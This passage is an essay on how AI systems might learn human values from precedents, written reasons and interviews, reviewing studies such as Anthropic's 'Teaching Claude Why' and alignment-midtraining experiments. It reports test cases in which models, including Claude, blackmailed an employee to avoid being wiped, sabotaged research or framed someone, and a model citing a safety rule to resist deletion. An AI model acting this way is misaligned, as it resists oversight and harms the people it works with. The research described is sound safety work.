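Suppose the hospice has an ethics committee, and that its files contain two decisions about comforting lies. (Both are invented.)

In the first case, a porter told a frightened woman in her last hours that her sister had rung to send her love. The sister had died the year before, but the woman had forgotten. The committee found the lie acceptable because the woman could no longer use the truth.

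In the second, a man with about two months to live asked his doctor whether his daughter had written. She hadn't, and the doctor blamed the post. The committee found this wrong because the man had asked a direct question and could have written to her himself if he had known the answer.

| | The nurse's patient | The porter's patient | The doctor's patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was death a day or two away at most? | Yes | Yes | No |
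| Did the patient ask a direct question? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could someone still contact the relative? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What did the committee decide? | | Acceptable | Wrong |

A simple program could compare two cases by adding up the weights of the features they share. The nurse's case shares only the nearness of death with the porter's, but shares the direct question and the living relative with the doctor's. If every feature has a weight of 1, the doctor's case scores 2 and the porter's scores 1, so the program follows the doctor's case and classifies the nurse's act as wrong. If nearness of death has a weight of 3 and the others stay at 1, the porter's case scores 3 and the doctor's scores 2, so the program classifies her act as not wrong. It gives this second result only if nearness of death has more weight than the other two features together.

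Neither decision contains these weights, so somebody has to supply them, and choosing them amounts to deciding the case. The list of features matters just as much. If the programmer splits the first row into "had a day or two left" and "was too ill to leave his bed", and both fit the porter's patient but not the doctor's, then equal weights give a tie at 2 to 2, even though the facts haven't changed.

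Using a language model makes this choice harder to see but still requires it. Chen and Zhang's instructions told the model that a past decision was relevant if the new comment showed "some similarities" to the old one, which is true of almost any two comments. This left the model to determine which similarities counted. If it marked both of the committee's decisions as precedents, each would have one vote, and the one whose text was closer to the new case would win. The outcome for the nurse could then depend on whether the committee's secretary had written that the sister "rang" or "got in touch".

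The committee's reasons narrow the choice by replacing the question of which case looks more similar with a question of fact that the ward could check. The committee excused the porter because his patient could make no use of the truth, not just because she was dying. The nurse made the same claim about her patient when she wrote that she couldn't see what good the truth would do. But her patient might have asked her to ring his son, and the son might have come. If so, the porter's case doesn't cover hers, however close to death her patient was. If the ward had no number for the son, the porter's case may cover hers.

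Written reasons don't always help this much. The committee might have written only that staff should be kind to the dying, which would excuse nearly everything. Lawyers also argue about how broadly to read a court's reasons. A model trained to give persuasive answers could pick whichever reading suits its user, which is the kind of manipulation that gave casuistry its bad name.

### Who chooses the precedents, and what happens to mistakes

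People shape a library of cases at every stage, though it can look neutral because nobody wrote its rules. A president appoints the engineers' board. Feng and colleagues chose the first questions, the experts and the kinds of reply the experts could consider. They note that case law belongs mainly to Western legal systems and want experts in other systems to take part. A court hears only the disputes that somebody can afford to bring and doesn't settle privately. If the hospice's committee hears only cases in which a relative has complained, its files will contain few lies that went undiscovered or that everybody was glad of.

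Courts follow earlier decisions, a practice known as *stare decisis*, which makes their rulings predictable but also preserves their mistakes. Chen and Zhang adopt this practice and treat every past judgement as a reliable source of truth. Suppose the committee was wrong about the porter, a program follows that decision in ten similar cases, and the hospice adds all ten to the library. The next search, for 15 cases, could then return at most four that condemn the lie and eleven that excuse it, though all eleven votes come from one human judgement.

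Old decisions can also go out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed, and that the society provides them only for historical purposes. A program that searched the opinions without the warning could recommend them as if they were still valid. Written reasons and citations make it easier to trace the effects of a bad decision. If ten later decisions cite the porter's case as their ground, an editor who withdraws it can find them. If the library recorded only verdicts, those ten would look like independent support for the porter's case.

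### Public reasons and private accounts

A court usually has to explain its decision to the losing side in writing. Strangers can read the explanation, later litigants can quote it, and a higher court can overturn the decision. The judge has also heard from both sides, so the dying man's son could supply whatever the nurse's account left out. A forum post or the nurse's write-up for her colleagues doesn't have to undergo cross-examination. Dissenting judges can also record why they think the majority was wrong.

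The reasons in a judgment may still not be the ones that moved the judge, who can confabulate as easily as a shopper explaining a choice of stockings. But Snoswell and colleagues hold that a justification is useful only if its author treats the same considerations as binding in similar cases, and publication lets others enforce that condition, which they can't do for reasons in a diary nobody else has read. A judge who excuses the porter because his patient could make no use of the truth will have to explain herself if she ignores that reason in a similar case next month.

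The same pressures make judgments a poor guide to whether an act was right and why the person did it. A court decides what the law allows, so it could find that the nurse broke no law without approving of what she did. Judges also write for an audience that expects impersonal reasons, and they leave out facts with no bearing on the ruling. The hospice's committee would probably leave out the death of the nurse's father that spring, since it neither justifies her lie nor makes it worse, but a learner would need to know about it to understand why she lied.

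## Training models on reasons as well as on behaviour

Unlike court rulings, most examples developers use to train language models don't include reasons. They pair a request with a good reply or record which of two replies a rater preferred. Since 2024, several teams have tested the effect of also explaining in the training material why the good reply is good. Some of the gains are large, but language models wrote most of the reasons, so the results show more about whether a model can learn from reasons than about what human testimony could teach it.

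### A test with blackmail in it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a serious fault in its Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had placed models from several companies in invented situations where doing wrong would help the models. In one, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair.

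Anthropic calls such set-ups honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. The team used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model misbehaved.

The team attributes the misbehaviour to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat, whereas in the honeypots the model acts on its own with tools such as email. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories. This explanation fits a result from the research test, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude, although it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

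### The right action, with more and less reasoning

The team first tried training on demonstrations. They generated situations much like the honeypots, let a model respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't misbehave, some 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, which means they trained the finished model a little further. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, probably because the reward model's scores were unreliable in these situations.

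Next, the team added instructions to the prompt for the model that wrote the transcripts, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training Claude, so the training data contained only the situation and the response. In the new transcripts, the assistant still refused the bait, but it discussed its ethical obligations at more length. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the material to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. When the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, the results were similar, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

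The published excerpts show that this comparison did not isolate the effect of giving reasons. In a transcript from the plain set, an assistant that assesses boat repairs declines to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In one from the improved set, an assistant facing an unfair performance measure lists its duties, refuses to falsify data, and plans to object through the proper channels. The second assistant gives more reasons than the first, but it also has a better plan.

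### Advice for somebody else's dilemma

Training on near copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the underlying fault. The team therefore built a dataset in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In an example they picked at random, the assistant faces no threat of shutdown. A cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks it how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests letting only reversible, low-impact measures run automatically.

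Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%, the same rate as training on a set of near copies 28 times as large. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had seen the drawback of near copies in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on them. That model almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

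To make the advice, Claude wrote a dilemma, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Skipping the revision of the dilemmas made no clear difference, but skipping the rewriting of the answers left the rate at 19%, barely better than with no training. Those original answers also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution, so discussing ethics was not enough by itself. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or the prose.

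| Training material | What the team measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies of the tests, correct behaviour | Average of three honeypots | 22% | 15% |
| Near copies with fuller ethical reasoning | Average of three honeypots | 22% | about 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | Average of three honeypots | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | Average of three honeypots | 22% | about 1% |
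| Advice without the final rewriting | Average of three honeypots | 22% | 19% |
| Documents about the constitution, and stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

### Documents and stories about the model

The last row comes from a different method, synthetic document training, which further trains a model on texts that a language model wrote in the style of ordinary documents or stories. The starting rate is higher because the team applied the method to a base model, which has had only pretraining. They then gave the model brief general chat training.

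Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, some of them critical. The team tried turning documents into questions and answers, but the model learned the constitution better from the documents. They also had models write fiction about AIs that behave well. Unlike a log of actions, a story can narrate a character's thinking as it decides. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good "mental health", such as those who set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not about blackmail and many were about ordinary conversations. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

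Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a smaller model on tasks meant to make it harmless. The versions that had read the documents kept their lead, but they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference. The team concludes that the model had not fully identified with the character the documents describe.

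Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. Their tests cover a small number of situations, so a score of zero doesn't guarantee safety (a later section covers incidents involving Claude models). They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models on Anthropic's own training system. They don't fully understand why the documents work, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

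### One taste in cheese, two sets of values

In a simpler experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) from Anthropic's fellowship programme trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to express the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. They had first trained one copy on synthetic documents that attributed these preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture.

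Both copies had the same cheese training, but the first went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies that had read the documents without the cheese training showed these values less strongly. The Decoder's account of the study, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026), adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

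The nurse's answer is ambiguous in the same way, and the reason she gives is meant to show a learner which motive to infer. In the experiment, the learner could rely on the explanation because the researchers chose it.

Li and colleagues named their method after the Model Spec, a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. "Midtraining" means that the model trains on the documents after pretraining and before it trains on the examples of good behaviour. For a more serious test, they wrote a specification about self-preservation, in which they explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then tested models in situations where an email assistant discovers that it may be replaced.

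Li and colleagues compared their method with deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. In the first stage of deliberative alignment, a model reasons step by step about a written specification before it answers. Developers then remove the specification from the prompt and train the model on both the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a judge that can see the specification. Li and colleagues imitated only the first stage, so the comparison below is not with the full method.

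| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the team's training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on the documents and on examples without step-by-step reasoning did better than models trained only on examples with such reasoning. But this advantage depends on the number of examples. When trained on up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, and no documents, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero. These tests also departed from the method's usual order. A member of the team explained in the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong that they had given the documents to models already trained as assistants.

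The team also compared explanations with more detailed rules by adding either the values behind each rule or subrules to the same five rules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to prevent what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model misinterprets a safety rule to justify bad behaviour. For example, its output might cite a rule against irreversible actions as a reason people must not delete it. On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

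### Small amounts of contrary evidence

The most thorough independent check so far is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026). They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, under which work goes to the qualified crews that have had the fewest runs. The charter doesn't mention price. Other models were trained on documents about clerks who maximise profit. All the models were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the same crew was the right choice under both principles.

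When the principles later conflicted, a model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the assignments, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation but followed it only 13% of the time, despite being trained on 190 million tokens about it.

Bayes' rule offers one way to understand this result. Assignments on which the two principles agree are not evidence for either one, however many there are. An assignment that breaks the charter to save money is very improbable if the clerk follows the charter and quite probable if it pursues profit. Nearly all the evidence from conduct was in those 164 examples, so a sensible learner might well revise its conclusion about which principle the clerk follows. But real training data contains mistakes, and it would be alarming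 for a developer if a few of them could outweigh everything the model had read about its values.

The model also learned less from the documents about rules that the assignments did not cover. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the assignments. In their largest model, the documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the examples in the documents rather than from the explanations.

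The same team repeated both of Li's experiments. The result on misbehaving agents held. In their own training runs with Qwen2.5-32B, 6% of responses were misaligned when training included the documents, and 44% when it did not. When 2% of the training examples opposed the specification, the rates rose to 31% and 65%, so the documents still helped but did not fully offset the opposing examples.

The cheese result held up less well. Baines and colleagues asked whether documents and cheese training together did more than the two did separately, which they measured as

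T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. If this sum is positive, the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese preferences and did not simply add a value of their own. Across six models and the two values, it was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Their Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. Most of these experiments used a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance, but the original result now looks like something that can happen and often doesn't.

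Other studies disagree about how long the effect of documents lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, including why they avoided the alternative, and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. After both models were trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, they scored about the same on most chat tests, and on average neither differed from a model given no such documents when using tools. But the model trained on the good examples did better on the blackmail test.

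These results may be compatible with Anthropic's. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic followed its documents with training for harmlessness, which may have reinforced their effect. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda similarly trained Google's Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its character and then on example conversations. They found that the conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations.

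### Adding a reason to a preference label

Reasons can also supplement preference labels. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had small language models explain why one reply in each pair had won. They then trained a model to do two things at once, which amounts to minimising

−log P(preferred reply wins) − γ · log P(reason | prompt, replies, label)

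The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict the label. The second penalizes the model for assigning a low probability to the stated reason, and γ (gamma) sets the weight of that penalty. If γ is zero, the model learns from the labels alone.

On one dataset, a model trained on 9,000 labels alone beat its starting version about 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. A model trained on reasons as well needed only 3,000 labels to match that, and eventually won more than 66% of the time. Its replies were also much shorter, with an average length of 364 against 2,021. Many of the reasons were that a reply was clear or concise, so part of the gain may have come from learning a general lesson about style, which is useful but has little to do with understanding particular choices.

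Just and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasons mattered. A model trained on shuffled reasons, each taken from a different pair of replies, won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. Wrong reasons clearly do harm, but these margins don't measure how much the right reasons helped, because a model that has learned to produce irrelevant explanations may have become worse at everything.

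Human-written reasons are rarer because they cost more to collect. *R-Align* (2026), which rewards a model for judging replies on the right grounds, cites HelpSteer3 as a dataset with detailed human critiques but says such datasets are scarce. For most of R-Align's training data, a language model was told which reply had won and then wrote a reason for that result. This resembles confabulation, except that the model never made the choice it is explaining. If a rater chose the reply about the phone line because it was shorter, the model might still give compassion as the reason.

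Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, did collect reasons from people, asking 599 annotators to compare messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. For each of 1,350 pairs of messages, at least two people marked whether either message leaked private information or omitted something relevant, chose the better one and explained their choice. Pairs of annotators agreed on the better message 78% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the researchers gave a language model these judgements and explanations before it scored new messages for the same task. Small models trained this way came closer to people's norms about privacy.

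The annotators' explanations are human moral reasoning in a usable form, but they are about what an invented agent should have done. The annotators hadn't made the decision themselves, and nobody they knew would suffer from a leak. They had to commit to an answer first, but could then revise their explanations after reading an AI-written comparison of the two messages. Since the judge saw labels and explanations together, the overall gain doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

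### Whose reasons the models learned

In the experiments by Anthropic and its fellows, people wrote the governing documents and the instructions, and models wrote nearly everything else. Claude invented the power grid architect who asks about automatic defences, wrote the answer to him, and revised it until it fitted the constitution. The answer therefore expresses values that Anthropic had already chosen and written down. Value learning was meant to be an alternative to writing values by hand, but these methods are better described as ways of getting handwritten values into a model.

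Model-written reasons also avoid the difficulties of testimony. They fit the act they explain, because the developer discards those that don't, and they rarely conflict with the document they are meant to support. The nurse, by contrast, gave two incompatible reasons for the same remark, thirty years apart. A developer who applied Anthropic's procedure to her story would have to decide before training which reason was right, and would probably keep the kinder one.

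Most of the evidence for the largest gains comes from a developer testing its own models. Li's study has independent support for its main result, but it shares several authors with Kutasov's, and both studies focus on AIs that misbehave to protect themselves or their goals. A model could improve in those situations, for example by no longer blackmailing engineers, without getting better at other moral judgements, such as what to tell a dying man.

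### Reasons, better answers or a better character

Kutasov and colleagues think their advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. But they would have seen the same result if Claude had learned from answers that were better in other ways, since rewriting improves several things at once. A developer could distinguish these explanations by having one editor improve only the prose of each answer and another improve only its reasons, without either changing the recommendation. If the answers with only better prose also brought the rate down to 1%, better reasons would not be needed to explain the result.

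It would also help to shuffle the reasons in the advice, as Just and colleagues did with preference labels, and to compare the result with that of training on equally long answers that describe the situation thoughtfully but give no reasons. If the model improved just as much when a sound recommendation came with a noble-sounding reason from another case, it would have learned to associate good conduct with a certain tone.

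That tone might be part of a character the model has learned. Stories about ordinary conversations reduced blackmail, which is hard to explain if the model learned only specific reasons, and easier if it formed a picture of the sort of assistant it is. To test this, researchers could give the same reasoning to one consistent assistant in one set of stories and to hundreds of unrelated doctors, clerks and machines in another. If only the stories with the consistent assistant reduced blackmail, and the reduction disappeared when the prompt gave the model another name, character would be the better explanation. Reasons and character may also work together, since people often judge someone's character by the reasons they give.

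The nurse's case shows how the explanations could predict different behaviour. Suppose a model trains on replies that excuse comforting lies because the patients can no longer use the truth. It then meets a patient who has six months to live and still needs to write a will. A model that learned the reason should tell him the truth, but one that learned that a kind assistant comforts the dying may lie to him too. If the training replies were just better written, that would give no reason to expect either response.

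An experiment on human testimony would use real cases, training some models on the reasons of nurses who had faced them and others on reasons that a model wrote for the same acts. If models learned less from the nurses' reasons, the cause might be the nurses' rougher writing, so some models should train on a version in which an editor had corrected only the style. The edits would need checking, because a language model asked to tidy "I couldn't stand there and watch his face" could easily turn it into a sentence about compassion and lose the most informative thing the nurse said.

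## Interviews and life stories as evidence of a person's values

If an interviewer isn't sure what the nurse meant by "I couldn't stand there and watch his face", they can ask her. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about another medical decision: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers often ask this question when they collect moral preferences for AI systems, partly because algorithms already help match donors with patients.

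Between January and July 2024, the team interviewed 20 members of the American public. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer asked which facts about a patient should count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the kidney and why. The descriptions covered six features, including years of life the patient would gain, number of dependants and time on the waiting list.

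Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because the suffering would be enormous even if only one child lost a parent. Several ignored the waiting list until a patient had been on it for about five years, since the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two counted children only if they were young, so that one fact about a patient determined the weight of another. (Philosophers call the general form of this idea holism about reasons, and the next section discusses it.)

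### Why a linear model misses these rules

Many systems that learn moral preferences use a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a participant gives a patient ten points for having any dependants, however many, and one point for each year of life gained. She picks a parent of one over a childless patient who would gain eight more years. She also picks a parent of one over a parent of three when the parent of one would gain four more years.

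If a linear model also gives one point per year, it must give more than eight points per dependant to reproduce her first choice and fewer than two to reproduce her second, so no single weight can reproduce both. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such choices would end up with a compromise weight and treat some of her answers as errors, even though she followed her rule every time.

A more flexible program could learn the threshold from enough choices, but not the reason for it. Some participants counted waiting time because they took it as a sign of urgency, some because it showed how long the patient had suffered, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in turn. All of them might make the same choices for years. If a new treatment made dialysis safe, those who cared about urgency would have little reason to keep counting waiting time, while those who cared about fairness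 would count it as before. A program trained only on their earlier choices could not predict this difference.

Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but realised while comparing two patients that the hours might indicate quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some said that more information might change their answer. A standard survey would record doubtful answers in the same way as confident ones.

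The interviews don't establish that participants decided in the way they described. Three comparisons are too few to check a stated threshold against someone's choices, and most participants who said they weighed features against each other couldn't give precise weights. Keswani and colleagues also noticed that many participants mixed up their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The recommended policy may be more useful for learning what people endorse, but anyone training a model on such interviews needs to know which of the two a participant is describing.

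### The same question on ten days

Two of the three pairs came from an earlier experiment in which many people had contradicted themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs recurred with the patients and features in a different order. The larger of their two studies analysed the answers of 52 people.

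Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answers on all six pairs.

If someone makes their usual choice 86% of the time, and each occasion is independent, their answers on any two occasions will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In most surveys that collect moral preferences for AI, people answer each question only once, so researchers can't tell a usual answer from an unusual one.

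Participants took longer on average over the unusual answers, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts even for someone whose values never change. These close cases are also the most informative about where a person draws the line, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, so the most useful questions for a learner get the least reliable answers.

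The team also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. With one common type of model, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This small gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, and more data makes models less erratic.

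For comparison, the researchers trained models on answers generated from a fixed rule, and these models agreed on 88.6% of pairs. Agreement was lower for real people, which the researchers took as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the fixed rule never made mistakes, and a person with constant values who occasionally made them would also have shown lower agreement. A fairer comparison would have used simulated answers with mistakes about as frequent as people's.

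### Which answer should count

If a person gives different answers on different days, a designer has to decide which ones the AI should learn from. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning to choose a recipient within minutes. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. A machine that predicted his choice perfectly would have learned the effects of his tiredness and any favouritism along with his values.

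Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose that machines instead predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They don't think this imposes an outside standard, because people already cite ignorance, confusion and bias when they criticise each other's moral judgements. On this view, the surgeon's values are closer to what he would endorse after sleeping and looking at the charts.

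The proposal distinguishes predicting what a person will say or do from learning what the person would endorse on reflection. Researchers can check a prediction against what the person later says or does, but they have no comparable check on what the person would endorse, because nobody can observe a perfectly informed and impartial surgeon. Learning what a person would endorse also requires deciding which influences count as biases, which takes normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

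Interviews offer a partial substitute, since an interviewer can ask which of two conflicting answers someone stands by. The four participants who changed their minds about kidneys gave reasons as they did so, which is some evidence that they preferred the later view, although another ten minutes of discussion might have changed their minds again.

### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to find out what people endorse. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion someone uses in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. If you are looking for a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you need it to be open and want it to be intimate, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what you care about.

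Their procedure is called moral graph elicitation, and it has five steps:

1. A participant picks one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the participant what an AI should consider when it replies. If the participant offers a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
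3. The program writes a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of the things that someone with this value attends to. The participant can edit the card until it seems right.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. The participant reads three of them and says whether the person became wiser.
5. Where a majority agrees that the person did, the program draws an arrow from the first card to the second and labels it with a context, such as "When advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

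Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one against something it neglected.

A card for the nurse might look like this (the example is invented):

> *Truth he can still use*
>
> - Decisions the patient still has time to make
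> - Signs that he wants an answer and not only company
> - People who could reach him if somebody rang them tonight

The list is more informative than the word "honesty", because another nurse might use that word but consider only whether each sentence she says is true.

To choose the best card for a context, the researchers used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. It treats each link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from highly ranked pages. Suppose 12 people read a story in which a nurse moves from "spare him pain" to "truth he can still use", and ten think she became wiser. Four people read a story in which she moves from that second value to a third, "bring the family while there is time", and three think she became wiser again. The second value has ten direct votes and the third has three. But with its usual settings, PageRank scores the three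 values at about 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, so the third ranks first, because support for the second value also counts toward the value that improves on it. This method can rank an insight first even if few people have seen it, but it could do the same for a mistake that only four people had looked at.

### What the moral graph trial found

The trial recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. About 97% ended up with a values card, and the median participant took 15 minutes. The graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which the arrows led from a value back to itself. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly, even when others had voted that a different one was wiser.

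Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted expertise to emerge without anyone naming the experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers ranked values by direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

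In another test, participants were about as likely to choose cards people had written for a different question (38.3%) as cards written for their own question (38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but cards too general to fit one question better than another would have produced the same result.

More seriously, GPT-4 wrote the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and his colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and suggest using people's real experiences instead. One could test this directly by showing half the participants an equally persuasive story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If many of them also called that progress, the arrows would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes more than what participants consider wise.

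The 89% who felt well represented were judging a card that a chatbot had drafted after a short conversation. People can accept a wrong description of their own views, like the volunteers who argued for moral opinions they had never marked. The researchers could have checked for this by occasionally altering an item on a participant's card to see whether they noticed.

The paper lists other limits. All the participants were American. Some conflicts are about power, and in those no value will strike both sides as wiser. The interview asks people what they themselves would attend to, but what suits a human adviser may not suit a machine. The paper also does not train a model, so it shows how to collect and arrange values but not whether a model that learned them would behave better.

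The same three researchers have since moved towards training and institutions. *Model Integrity*, a 2024 essay by Edelman and Klingefjord, describes a small Llama model they fine-tuned on synthetic conversations to answer in line with explicit values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which all three wrote with a larger group, argues that preference rankings and unstructured text both represent values poorly, and proposes richer representations for AI systems and for institutions such as markets and democracies. Neither is a large test of whether models trained on people's own values cards make better decisions.

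### The life story interview

A values card describes how someone approaches one kind of choice, whereas a life narrative can show how the person came to hold that value and what they have given up for it. Psychology's best-known method for collecting life narratives is the Life Story Interview, which Dan McAdams developed in the 1990s and which usually takes about two hours. An earlier section described his work on redemption sequences and other storytelling conventions.

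The interviewer first asks the person to divide their life into chapters, as if it were a book, and summarise each one. The person then describes particular scenes, including a high point, a low point, a turning point and an occasion when they acted wisely. For each scene, they say what happened, who was there, what they were thinking and feeling, and what the scene says about them as a person. Later questions cover the future, the greatest challenge they have faced, and their religious and political beliefs, including how those have changed. The interviewer also asks directly what they think is the most important value in human living.

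This order helps with value learning because people describe episodes before they name their values. The nurse might describe the evening with the dying man as her turning point and, an hour later, say that honesty matters most. A learner could compare the two and try to work out why she considered that evening a turning point if all she did was comfort a patient. The disadvantage is that the interviewer asks for a turning point even if the person never had one.

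Some evidence links life stories to how people behave. Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer (2007) gave life story interviews to 50 Canadians who had won national awards for bravery or for years of caring for others, and to 50 people of similar backgrounds who had won none. The award winners' stories contained more redemption and more memories of people who had helped them in childhood. But they told their stories after receiving the awards, and public praise for a good deed may well change how someone remembers their earlier life.

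Psychologists traditionally score such transcripts by hand for a few themes, which discards most of what people said. A language model can process the whole transcript, so researchers can now test how much they can learn about a person from a long interview.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The interviewer began by asking for their life story, and its questions came from the American Voices Project, a national study of everyday life. Participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers then gave a language model one person's transcript and had it answer other questions as that person would. They call the result an agent.

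The team measured attitudes with the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The table shows the share of a participant's answers that each kind of simulation got right in the latest version of the study.

| What the simulation used | Accuracy on attitudes |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts, such as age and sex | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
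| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| A model fine-tuned on other participants' self-reports and answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

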